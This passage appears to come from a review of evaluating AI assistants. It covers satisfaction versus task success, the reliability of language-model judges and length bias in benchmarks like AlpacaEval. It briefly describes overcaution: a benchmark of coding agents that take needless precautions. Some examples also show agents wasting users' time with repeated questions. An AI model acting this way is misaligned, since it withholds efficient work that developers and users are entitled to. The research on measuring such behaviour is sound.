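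The gap between 0.85 and 0.21 overstates the difference between onlookers and users. The low figures come from a small model, Qwen3-8B, rating single replies, while the high ones come from much stronger models rating whole conversations. Some of those conversations involved broken agents, and large differences in quality make agreement easier. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, the correlation rose to 0.42 in a test on 20 of the users. That is still far below 0.85, which suggests that much of what satisfies a particular person isn't visible in the text of the reply.

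### What people were told beforehand

Users' expectations also affect their ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a model's reputation from that of its ability, using three GPT models and three Claude models of increasing ability. Before starting, each of 162 participants saw a page that named and described a model from the family they would use. A third read about the model they would actually use, a third read about a better one, and the rest read about a worse one.

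Participants then used the model for three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. They rated the model's usefulness, ease of use and apparent intelligence before and after the tasks.

The flattering description raised ratings before participants had used the model. Those who expected the better model gave it an average of 4.21 out of 5 for usefulness and ease, against 3.96 from those who expected the worse one. For intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7. These are moderate effects of 0.43 and 0.66 standard deviations. After the three tasks, participants who had expected too much lowered their ratings, and those who had expected too little raised theirs. The gap narrowed, but Morabito and colleagues report that it did not close completely.

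The description participants read of a model did not detectably change the quality of their work, though better models did help them produce better work. So two people could get equally good results from the same model and still rate it differently.

The researchers also looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. All the figures below are in standard deviations.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease | Change in perceived intelligence |
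|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in the user's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality is statistically significant, but quality was hard to measure. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only about 0.30 with people's, which is also how well people agreed with each other about jokes and job applications. That much random error could hide a modest effect. The strong result for expectations is also less surprising because someone who says that a model exceeded their expectations has almost said that their opinion of it went up.

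The ISO definition ties satisfaction to expectations, so satisfaction should not be treated as a measure of quality. If a company advertises its new model heavily, users may rate the same reply differently than they would have a week earlier. Researchers who want to compare replies should hide the model's name, as Chatbot Arena does, or ask people beforehand what they expect.

### High ratings, lukewarm comments

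A numerical rating can also obscure what the user thinks. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people chat with one of six unnamed models for 10 to 15 minutes. A separate language model then interviewed them about the experience and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The study produced 1,206 usable sessions.

The average rating was 4.58, close to perfect, but participants' comments in interviews were less positive. Another model scored the comments as bad (1), mediocre (2) or good (3), and general impressions averaged 1.97. People thought the models were better at understanding their requests (2.60) than at meeting their needs (2.29). The ratings correlated only weakly with the sentiment of the comments. Llama, for instance, had the highest average rating of the six models but the second-lowest score for general impressions.

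Participants repeatedly complained about verbosity, and one said that "the bot talks too much". Such complaints are hard to see in a rating of 4.58. But brevity alone was not enough to please participants, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the fewest words per conversation and received the least favourable comments.

The comments are not necessarily more honest than the ratings. The interviewer asked what could be improved, which prompts even contented people to find fault. The participants were paid workers on a site that required a high approval record to take part, and some may have thought it safest to be kind. When most people give a 5, the ratings also vary too little to show much correlation with other measures. Still, a developer who saw only the ratings would not learn that people found the bot long-winded.

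### What success measures miss

Satisfaction is still useful because measures of success have gaps of their own. An agent that takes 40 minutes to change the T-shirt order and asks for the same order number six times gets full marks on a check of the final database, but the customer would rate it lower.

*ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary precautions by AI coding agents, surveys satisfaction only for runs in which the agent completed its task, so a simple measure of success would score them all the same. Participants imagine they are the developer responsible. They give a run 5 if the code is easy to maintain, the time suits the task and nothing needs correcting, and 1 if the code would be hard to maintain, the agent took far too long or the output needs extensive corrections. They also mark each action they consider unnecessary, so the results show where the waste was as well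 as how much it bothered them.

Satisfaction ratings can also reflect needs that the test doesn't check for. In the customer service study, anxious and sceptical customers got what they needed equally often, but their satisfaction, as estimated by a model, differed by 1.2 points out of 7. An anxious customer may want reassurance about a charge, and a database check can't show whether they got it. Walker's measure of success likewise left out the express train. ProactBench requires a rubric for every such need, but a user can be pleased that the assistant anticipated a need even if no rubric covers it.

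Satisfaction also matters in practice because people who are irritated by an assistant can leave its replies unfinished or stop using it, and then its accuracy no longer helps them. Lewis and Sauro cite research from the 1980s showing that how easy and useful people find a product affects whether they intend to use it, and that this intention affects whether they do.

Bodhwani and colleagues accept this argument despite their results, and recommend measuring both satisfaction and success, since neither is a reliable substitute for the other.

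### When users can judge success for themselves

How closely satisfaction follows success should depend on whether and when users can see the result. A maths tutoring example from the same study shows one extreme, because people who need a tutor are often the least able to catch the tutor's mistakes. The task was to count the passes when eleven players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, but then gave a total of 165 instead of 330. A human rater still gave the conversation 10 out of 10.

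With the funny phrases in the expectations study, by contrast, there is no hidden answer. If the person who asked finds the phrase funny, it has done its job. Most requests fall somewhere in between:

| Request | What the user knows after reading | When failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a funny phrase | Whether it is funny | At once |
| Boil an egg with a soft yolk | Whether the instructions are clear | Minutes later, on opening the egg |
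| Find the last train | Whether the reply gives a time | That night, on the platform |
| Change a T-shirt order | Whether the agent says it is done | Days later, when the parcel arrives |
| Check software against a privacy law | Whether the explanation sounds plausible | Perhaps never, without an expert |

For the egg, the train and the T-shirt, researchers could learn much more by asking again later. A rating given on reading the reply reflects its clarity, tone and length, and the user's prior expectations, while one given later also reflects whether the reply worked. This may be why people in product surveys complain about accuracy even though they give good scores overall. One ChatGPT user told Lewis and Sauro that its output "needs to be proofread every time", which people learn from experience.

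Asking users to rate their satisfaction later doesn't help if they never discover the problem. The programmer who accepted the password file would probably be just as satisfied a month later. It also doesn't help with rare dangers. Most people who follow the bleach instructions that lack the warning will clean their grout without producing chlorine gas, and will sincerely report that the answer was excellent. In such cases, someone who knows the risks has to rate effectiveness.

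## How reliable a language model is as a rater

Consulting experts on the dangers of bleach or the details of a privacy law is slow and expensive, so developers usually want a language model to rate the answers instead. Whether they can rely on the model depends on which of four things they need from it.

| Question | How to check | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge repeat itself? | Have it rate the same answers twice | It may make the same mistake both times |
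| Does it agree with people on single answers? | Compare its ratings with theirs, allowing for chance | People may have missed the same faults |
| Does it rank systems as people do? | Compare average scores | It may be wrong about many single answers |
| Does it use the whole scale? | Count how often it gives each score | It may give the right mix of scores to the wrong answers |

A language model may give the same answer a different score when it rates it a second time. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven model judges rate answers twice with identical instructions, at the setting that should make their output least random. The two scores matched in 64% to 98% of cases, depending on the judge and the collection of answers. The lowest figure comes from a ten-point scale, on which exact matches are harder to achieve.

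A model judge can also be consistent because it gives nearly every answer the same rating. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, the study of software failures, three model judges rated each of 24 explanations 12 times. Grok 4.1 Fast gave the same verdict on brevity every time for 92% of the explanations, but more than 99% of its brevity verdicts were passes.

Ranking systems is easier than rating single answers because random errors average out over many answers, which helps to explain the correlation of 0.94 across services in User Reported Scenarios. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, check reports from three AI research assistants against 931 yes-or-no criteria. The judges ranked the assistants in the same order but disagreed on about one in five individual verdicts (kappa 0.53). Both put Google's assistant ahead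 of OpenAI's, but an older judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, had put OpenAI's narrowly ahead.

### High agreement with a low kappa

Suppose a person and a model judge each decide whether 100 replies are too long:

| | Judge: acceptable | Judge: too long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: acceptable** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Person: too long** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The person and the judge agree on 87 of the 100 replies. They both accept 85 and both consider 2 too long. Since the person accepts 90% of the replies and the judge 93%, they would agree by chance on 0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.07, or 84.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.844) ÷ (1 − 0.844), or about 0.17. The judge found only two of the ten replies that the person considered too long. If the judge had accepted every reply without reading it, agreement would have risen to 90% and kappa would have fallen to 0.

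In the study of failure explanations, one criterion was whether an explanation told the developer what to do next. People passed the explanation in 90.3% of their verdicts on this criterion, so Grok matched 90.3% of them by passing every explanation. That was the highest match rate of the three judges, but Grok's kappa is 0. GPT-5 mini matched 84.7% of the verdicts, but its kappa is higher, at about 0.13 when calculated from the published pass rates.

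*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* concludes that model judges can reliably substitute for people in rating whether an explanation identifies the problem, makes its cause clear and suggests what to do. It bases this on raw agreement of 74% to 88%, but the corresponding kappas are much weaker, from about −0.02 to 0.16. The published figures imply that at least half of the 12 participants passed every explanation on all three criteria. The sample had no clearly bad explanations, so the study can't show whether the judges would have caught one.

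### How human disagreement limits a judge

If 8 of 12 people consider an explanation short enough and 4 consider it too long, a judge can match at most 67% of their verdicts, by siding with the majority.

For brevity, the highest agreement with people's ratings that a judge could reach across all 24 failure explanations was 67%. The three judges averaged 58%, no better than if they had passed every explanation, since people gave a pass 58% of the time. The judges gave a pass 90% of the time. The participants also rated brevity the hardest criterion to apply, at 2.82 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 5.

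A judge can also match people's labels more often than individual raters do, even if it doesn't understand the answers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested judges on several collections that people had already rated. On one collection of long answers, individual raters matched the rounded average of the other raters 55% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-priced OpenAI model, matched the human label 72% of the time, but a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68%.

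On a collection of assistant replies, three language models tested as judges were right between 39% and 55% of the time, while giving the same prediction every time was right 60% of the time. A report that a judge agrees with people 55% of the time means little without such a baseline.

### Agreement varies by criterion

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own tasks and judge how its replies feel to use. They surveyed 51 people, nearly all with technical backgrounds. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model and 86% had found one that felt very different from what its test scores suggested. When judging replies, 92% considered correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the reply fitted into their work.

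Itzhak and colleagues drew up a list of criteria from the survey and 40 published comparisons of models. Six graduate students then compared pairs of coding replies from the point of view of a described user, either a beginner or an experienced developer. They chose the better reply or declared a tie, first on each of seven criteria and then overall. Three model judges did the same. The table gives the average kappa for ordinary coding questions.

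| Criterion | Between two people | Between a person and a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and style | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Suitability for the described user's role | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Fit with the user's work | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Clarity | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Attention to context | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Human-like manner | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Cognitive load | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Cognitive load, or how mentally tiring a reply is, comes closest to what ISO calls efficiency. Two people rating it agreed no more than they would by chance. Tone, which belongs with satisfaction, was the easiest to agree on. A company that validated its language-model judge on tone could not assume it was equally good at recognising tiring replies.

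The exact values are very uncertain because the figures for pairs of people rest on only 35 shared comparisons. Itzhak and colleagues also left out very long replies and pairs on which the model judges could not agree, which made the task easier. Much of the disagreement was about whether to declare a tie. Across all criteria and pairs of raters, agreement rose from 57% to 79% when the researchers excluded ties.

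The students agreed much more on which reply was better overall (94% of cases, kappa 0.80). The kappa between a student and a model judge was 0.78. The students could usually tell which reply would suit the user, even when they disagreed about the reasons. So a reliable overall usability score doesn't guarantee reliable scores for effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction.

The students agreed much less often when the researchers rewrote the coding questions to include the user's requirements, which made the questions and replies longer. On eight such comparisons, two students agreed only 40% of the time, with a kappa of −0.17. The model judges agreed with one another every time, partly because of how the researchers had chosen the comparisons. Several students admitted skimming long replies and relying on rules of thumb. Human ratings may therefore be least trustworthy for long replies,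 where a judge of efficiency most needs testing.

### Predicting what a particular person would say

Most validation studies average people's ratings and treat differences between raters as noise. *LLM-Rubric*, from researchers at Microsoft, tries to predict the differences. It rates a whole conversation in four steps:

1. A language model answers nine questions about the conversation, one at a time. Eight are narrow, covering qualities such as naturalness, citations, repetition, conciseness and efficiency. The ninth asks how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4.
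2. For each question, the researchers record the probability the model assigns to every possible answer, not just its top choice.
3. A small neural network takes all these probabilities and predicts how a particular human rater would answer. For rater *a*, its hidden layers use weights of the form *W* + *Wᵃ*, where *W* is the same for everyone and *Wᵃ* is specific to that rater.
4. The predicted rating is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the network gives scores 1 to 4 probabilities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%, the prediction is 2.8.

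The network can learn, for example, that one rater never gives a 4 and that another dislikes missing citations. It learned from 741 sets of ratings that 24 professional annotators gave to artificial conversations about Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. For the final test, 13 of these annotators talked to the assistants and rated 223 of their own conversations, so the satisfaction ratings came from the people who had asked the questions.

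The table shows how closely each method predicted those ratings. The typical error is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error.

| Method | Typical error (scale of 1–4) | Correlation with the user's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the average from the artificial conversations | 0.82 | None |
| Asking the model for satisfaction directly | 0.90 | 0.14 |
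| Asking directly, then adjusting to each rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine questions, adjusted to each rater | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| As above, plus the user's own answers to the eight narrow questions | 0.29 | 0.72 |

When asked directly about satisfaction, the model did worse than a constant guess. The full method's error was about half that of the constant guess. Without the adjustment to individual raters, the error was 0.60, so knowing who was rating improved accuracy greatly.

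The model's direct ratings for repetition, conciseness and efficiency barely correlated with people's ratings (0.03 to 0.06). But the questions about conciseness and efficiency still helped to predict satisfaction when combined with the others. Leaving out conciseness raised the prediction error from 0.42 to 0.53, and leaving out efficiency raised it to 0.51. Leaving out repetition made almost no difference.

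*LLM-Rubric* reports a halved error that is hard to reconcile with its modest correlations. In cross-validation on the artificial conversations, the full method had an error of 0.40, against 0.82 for the constant guess. If the constant guess was close to the true average, an improvement this large requires a correlation of nearly 0.9, but the paper reports a correlation of 0.40. The ranking of the methods is therefore more convincing than the size of the improvement.

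The language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, and current models are far more capable. In a newer test from *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash rated satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity directly. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.79 with the reference scores, but a language model had written both the conversations and the reference scores, so this doesn't show agreement with people. When Qwen3-8B, a small newer model, predicted Chinese users' ratings without any information about the users, it did about as badly as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

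### Faults in using the scale

The conversations in that newer test come from CHARM-100, a set of 100 conversations that Rao and Callison-Burch created with known faults, such as natural wording combined with false content. On the four qualities with graded scales, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference score exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, but was within one step of it 85% to 93% of the time. It tended to choose scores near the ends of the scale, and its scores were too high on average.

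With a cap like the one in the mould example, a judge that rates effectiveness one step too high could count a failed reply as a success.

The judge was particularly bad at detecting verbosity. It classified length correctly in 81% of the conversations and identified 70% of the replies labelled too brief, but only 14% of those labelled too verbose. The labels reflect another model's standard of verbosity, which people may not share. Still, the result is consistent with the failure explanations, which people often considered too long but model judges nearly always passed.

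The numbers on a scale can also influence a judge's scores. Kim and colleagues tested this by reversing the numbers while keeping the descriptions, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A score of *s* on a reversed five-point scale corresponds to 6 − *s* on the original, so a judge that follows the descriptions should give the same score after conversion.

Because judges don't always give the same judgment twice, Kim and colleagues subtracted the agreement after reversal from the agreement between two ordinary runs. The table gives some of the results for 1,600 summaries.

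| Judge | Same score in two ordinary runs | Same score after reversal | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 |

Gemma was the most repeatable of these judges but also one of the most sensitive to the direction of the scale. Across seven judges and five collections, reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations. It also changed how systems ranked. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the rank correlation between the two directions was only 0.29 in one collection.

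The effect was usually smallest for consistency, which a judge can check by comparing a summary with its source, and largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that criteria requiring an overall impression may be more vulnerable to it, though their data include exceptions. If they are right, it is safer to ask a model judge "Does the reply include the bleach warning?" than "How efficient is this reply?"

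### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several judges should improve accuracy if their mistakes differ. Suppose three judges each give the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. A majority of them will be right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 of the time, or about 90%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, at three times the cost of using one judge.

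In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested how much the mistakes of different automated judges overlap. They had three language models from different companies and two "decision models", which give each permitted answer a probability but write no explanation, judge 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. The pairs came from seven benchmarks that include human judgments.

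They mostly made errors on the same cases. On the most confident errors of Jev, one of the decision models, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have done so. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors too.

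On all seven collections with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On one collection of assistant replies, the judges' average agreement was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with people, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that their ratings are right.

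Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the labels. In a collection of learners' essays, nearly half of the human averages fell exactly halfway between two scores, and the researchers rounded them up. Most of the judges were also stricter than the human raters on most of the graded collections, perhaps because people followed conventions that the rubric didn't state. Either problem would make several judges appear to make the same mistake, but it would not make a panel of them any better at predicting people's ratings.

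Rao and Callison-Burch also tried letting a decision model give the verdict when it was confident and passing the other cases to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, this raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, and the main benefit was lower cost.

### What the remedies achieve

Describing what each score means is good practice, but a judge may not follow the descriptions. *LLM-Rubric* described most scores, and the judge's direct ratings still correlated poorly with human ratings. In the reversal experiment, the ratings changed even though the descriptions stayed the same. Neither study compared a judge with and without descriptions, so they can't show how much the descriptions helped.

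Yes-or-no items work best when the question is specific. In a test from *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash checked university chemistry answers for 27 specific points and matched the teaching assistants' verdicts 78% of the time. People and judges in the failure study also gave yes-or-no verdicts on brevity, but agreement was little better than chance. Asking "Is it concise?" instead of "How concise is it?" leaves the rater just as unsure what the reader needs.

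Calibrating a judge on a sample of human ratings has the best evidence, though the gains vary. Showing the chemistry judge five graded answers raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of its 819 verdicts, the examples corrected 54 and made 32 correct ones wrong. An older, much smaller model trained specifically on such verdicts reached 86.8%. On CHARM-100, removing the examples lowered two judges' accuracy by 0.6 and 2.7 points but raised a third judge's by 2.1. In *LLM-Rubric*, adjusting the satisfaction score alone reduced the error only from 0.90 to 0.78. Calibration can correct a judge that is consistently too generous, but it can't add information that the judge's ratings lack.

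On CHARM-100, asking the same judge several times raised Gemini 3 Flash's exact accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4 nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. A panel of three different models scored 57.1%, while its best member scored 60.4% alone. Another member, Llama 3.1 8B, had an average kappa of about 0, so a third of the votes were close to random. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each version only once, and some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

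A more promising use of a second run is to average the ordinary rating with one from the reversed scale, converted back to the original scale. Kim and colleagues found that this brought the judge's ratings closer to human ones in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and collection. Most gains were small. For example, Gemma's rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries rose from 0.39 to 0.41. Averaging any two runs can remove some random error, so the reversal may account for only part of the gain.

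### Validating a judge on the three usability criteria

The human ratings for different criteria have to come from different people, because an expert can identify a missing warning but can't say how satisfied a beginner felt. The language model also has to rate replies better than a simple rule that involves no understanding of them.

| Criterion | Who provides the ratings | What they record | Simple rule to beat |
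|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Two or more people who know the subject and its risks | Whether each essential item is present and correct | Passing every reply |
| Efficiency | Several people with the intended reader's level of knowledge | Which words they would cut, and whether the reply is too short, right or too long | Scoring by word count |
| Satisfaction | The people who asked the questions | A rating from 1 to 5 after reading, and another after acting on the reply | Each user's average past rating |

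For satisfaction, agreement with onlookers is not enough, as the customer service study showed.

With these ratings, a developer can validate a judge as follows:

1. Decide what the judge is for. Choosing between two systems requires accurate averages, while blocking a dangerous reply requires accurate verdicts on single answers.
2. Collect real questions and replies, and include enough bad replies. If only 5% of replies omit an essential warning, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten such omissions, too few to test whether the judge finds them.
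3. Measure how well people agree with one another, separately for each criterion. If kappa is near 0, clarify the rubric and collect new ratings before testing any judge.
4. Adjust the judge's instructions, examples and calibration on one part of the sample. Test it on another part, with different questions.
5. Report kappa, the share of bad replies the judge caught, the share of good replies it wrongly rejected and how often it used each score. For graded scores, also report how far it was too high or too low on average.
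6. Repeat the test with the same instructions, then with the scale reversed. If reversal changes many more scores than repetition does, reword the scale, average both directions or choose another judge.
7. Read the replies on which the judge and the people disagree, especially the long ones, because the human raters may have skimmed them.
8. Test again after changing the judge model, the rubric or the type of question.

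The number of bad replies needed to test a judge depends on how serious the fault is. If a judge catches 40 of 50 missing warnings, its catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Even if it catches all 50, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch about 300 out of 300. Developers can easily create such cases by deleting the warning from otherwise good replies, but they should also include replies whose writers left it out on their own.

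## Whether raters favour longer answers

Model judges tend to score longer answers higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines models that judge medical answers. Among answers to the same question, after controlling for which model wrote them, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better and scored 0.59 higher on the rubric. In six-turn conversations, the difference in rank was three places.

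This doesn't prove that the judges were biased. A longer medical answer may deserve its higher score because it mentions a drug interaction that a shorter one omits. Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content warrants, so a test for it has to hold the content fixed.

### Padding, cutting and matching

Researchers can separate length from content in three main ways. They could pad the 26-word reply about mouldy grout, which includes the warning about vinegar, to 70 words by restating its instructions. A rater should then call the two versions equal or prefer the shorter one. They could also cut the 26-word reply's last sentence, which leaves the 12-word reply without the warning, and the rater should then prefer the longer version. Or they could compare two 60-word replies, one that explains how far to dilute the bleach and one that describes the biology of mould,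 so that length can't explain a preference for either.

| Test | Answers compared | Sound verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | An answer and a longer version with nothing new | A tie or the shorter one | The extra words may make the answer clearer |
| Cutting | A complete answer and the same answer with part removed | The longer one | A rater that only counts words passes |
| Matching | Two answers of similar length | The one with better content | Both may be far too long |

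Padding and cutting tests are most informative together, because only a rater that responds to content does well on both. A rater that always picks the longer answer passes every cutting test but fails every padding test, and one that always picks the shorter answer fails the cutting tests.

### Length as a carrier of information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects judges mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide the quality of an answer into two parts:

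Quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that a rater will accept the answer, and covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. By definition, it does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and usually grows as the answer gets longer. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how much of the text could not be predicted from the question.

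They tested this on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers with a fixed baseline model's. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Here GPT-4 wrote the answers, supplied the baseline and acted as judge, so unchanged answers would win 50% of the time.

In the first experiment, Hu and colleagues varied desirability and kept information mass roughly constant. They pasted the same answer three times in a row, or asked GPT-4 for long answers full of broad, unrelated details. Both kinds of longer answer won less than half the time. Asking for logical answers raised the win rate. In the second experiment, they varied the amount of information by asking for concise or detailed answers. The concise answers won 16.0% of the time and the detailed ones 65.8%.

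They also had GPT-4 answer every instruction at five different lengths and compared the results with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, an answer's win rate rose with its length up to about 700 words, then fell slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent.

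In the experiments, GPT-4 did not simply favour the answer with more words, since an answer lost when repetition tripled its length. But information mass is a poor guide to what a reader needs. A paragraph on medieval lime mortar may be just as hard to predict from a question about mould as the warning about vinegar. If GPT-4 prefers the reply with the lime mortar, then under the theory, its information mass explains the preference, but a person trying to clean a bathroom would consider that paragraph padding.

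The researchers' remedy, AdapAlpaca, has baseline answers in all five length ranges and compares each new answer with one from the same range. To check it, they had 25 people who work with language models compare answers side by side. With matched lengths, concise GPT-4 answers won 29.6% of the time according to people and 28.4% according to the judge. Detailed answers won 56.0% and 55.4% of the time, respectively.

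Matching answers by length removes the advantage of a longer answer, but also any penalty for it. If a model writes 700 words about boiling an egg, AdapAlpaca compares them with another 700-word answer, and one of the two must win even though both waste several minutes of the reader's time.

### The length-controlled win rate

An older remedy is to correct the results for length afterwards. By early 2024, developers could raise a model's AlpacaEval score just by asking it to write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline at the time, won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The paper's correction is meant to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length.

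Their method is a logistic regression, which turns a sum of terms into a probability between 0 and 1. For each comparison, the predicted probability that the tested model wins is:

logistic(model term + *φ* × tanh(*d*) + instruction term)

The model term measures how much better or worse the tested model is than the baseline in general. The instruction term accounts for some questions being harder than others. In the middle term, *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences, and *φ* is how strongly length affects the judge's choices for this model. Because tanh flattens out, a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one.

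After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set *d* to 0 for every question, which removes the middle term, and average the resulting probabilities.

Suppose a model is slightly worse than the baseline, with a model term of −0.4, and that *φ* is 1 and the instruction term is 0. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, tanh(1) is 0.76, the sum is 0.36 and the predicted probability of winning is 59%. If its answer is one standard deviation shorter, the sum is −1.16 and the probability is 24%. Setting *d* to 0 leaves −0.4 in both cases, which gives 40%. The correction lowers the long answer's probability by 19 percentage points and raises the short one's by 16.

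On real data, the correction narrowed the range for GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models a difference of this size could be chance (p = 0.07). An older version of GPT-4 that wrote comparatively short answers rose 20 places in the ranking.

The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the many losses to the answers' short length and predicted that the model would do well at full length. The win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of *φ* reduced this to 12.2%.

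Even when nobody cheats, the regression has to estimate the result at equal length from the answers the model wrote. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that this requires some long and some short answers from every model. If a model always writes far more than the baseline, there are no answers of equal length to learn from. The paper suggests that this may have distorted the result for one of its own models, whose answers had grown by an average of 1,883 characters.

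A more basic objection is that some necessary content takes more words. Suppose a model adds a necessary safety warning to some of its answers, and the judge prefers those answers because of the warnings. These answers are also longer, so the regression assigns part of the credit to length, and setting *d* to 0 removes that part. The formula cannot distinguish 20 words about chlorine gas from 20 words about medieval builders. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek V4 Pro had a record that the user liked short answers, its median answer shrank from 530 words to 152, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 96% to 89%. A rating that ignores length should still reflect that loss, but one that treats the loss as an effect of length will partly cancel it.

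Hu and colleagues compared the corrected rate with people's choices. Each row below compares a set of GPT-4's answers with its ordinary ones. For the last row, the prompt asked GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Answers | People | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

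The uncorrected rate was closer to people's choices in every row, because people preferred the detailed answers too. This is compatible with the corrected rate's improved correlation with Chatbot Arena, since the two rates suit different purposes. Dubois and colleagues wanted to rank models and considered it a fault if a change of prompt altered a model's score, so the corrected rate was better for them. The uncorrected rate is better for predicting which of two actual answers people will choose, because readers don't correct for length when they choose.

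### What newer tests of judges found

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran both a padding test and a cutting test on five model judges. Soumik writes that earlier work, such as the CALM benchmark of biases in model judges, examined biases one at a time and did not compare remedies.

For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers. The short answers averaged 64 words, and the expanded versions, which were meant to add elaboration but no new facts, averaged 178. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. For the cutting test, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each one off at the end of a sentence, leaving about 40% of its length. A third test compared the same content in plain prose and with formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold text. In the table,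 a positive score means the judge preferred the longer or the formatted version.

| Judge | Padding | Padding, after step-by-step analysis | Cutting: share correct | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 0.88 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 1.00 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 1.00 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 0.96 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 1.00 | +0.68 |

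Three of the judges preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude leaned towards short ones. The claim in one passage of the paper that all five preferred concise answers appears to be left over from an earlier calculation that used the chosen answer's position instead of its length.

With 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to 0.28 either way. Claude favoured the shorter answer in only six more pairs than it favoured the longer one, which is weak evidence that it prefers brevity. Also, in 16 of the pairs, Gemini's "expansion" was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was not a padded one. The high scores for cutting are reassuring, but the test was easy, because an answer that has lost more than half its text is easily recognised as incomplete. A judge could pass it and still overlook a single missing sentence, such as the one about vinegar.

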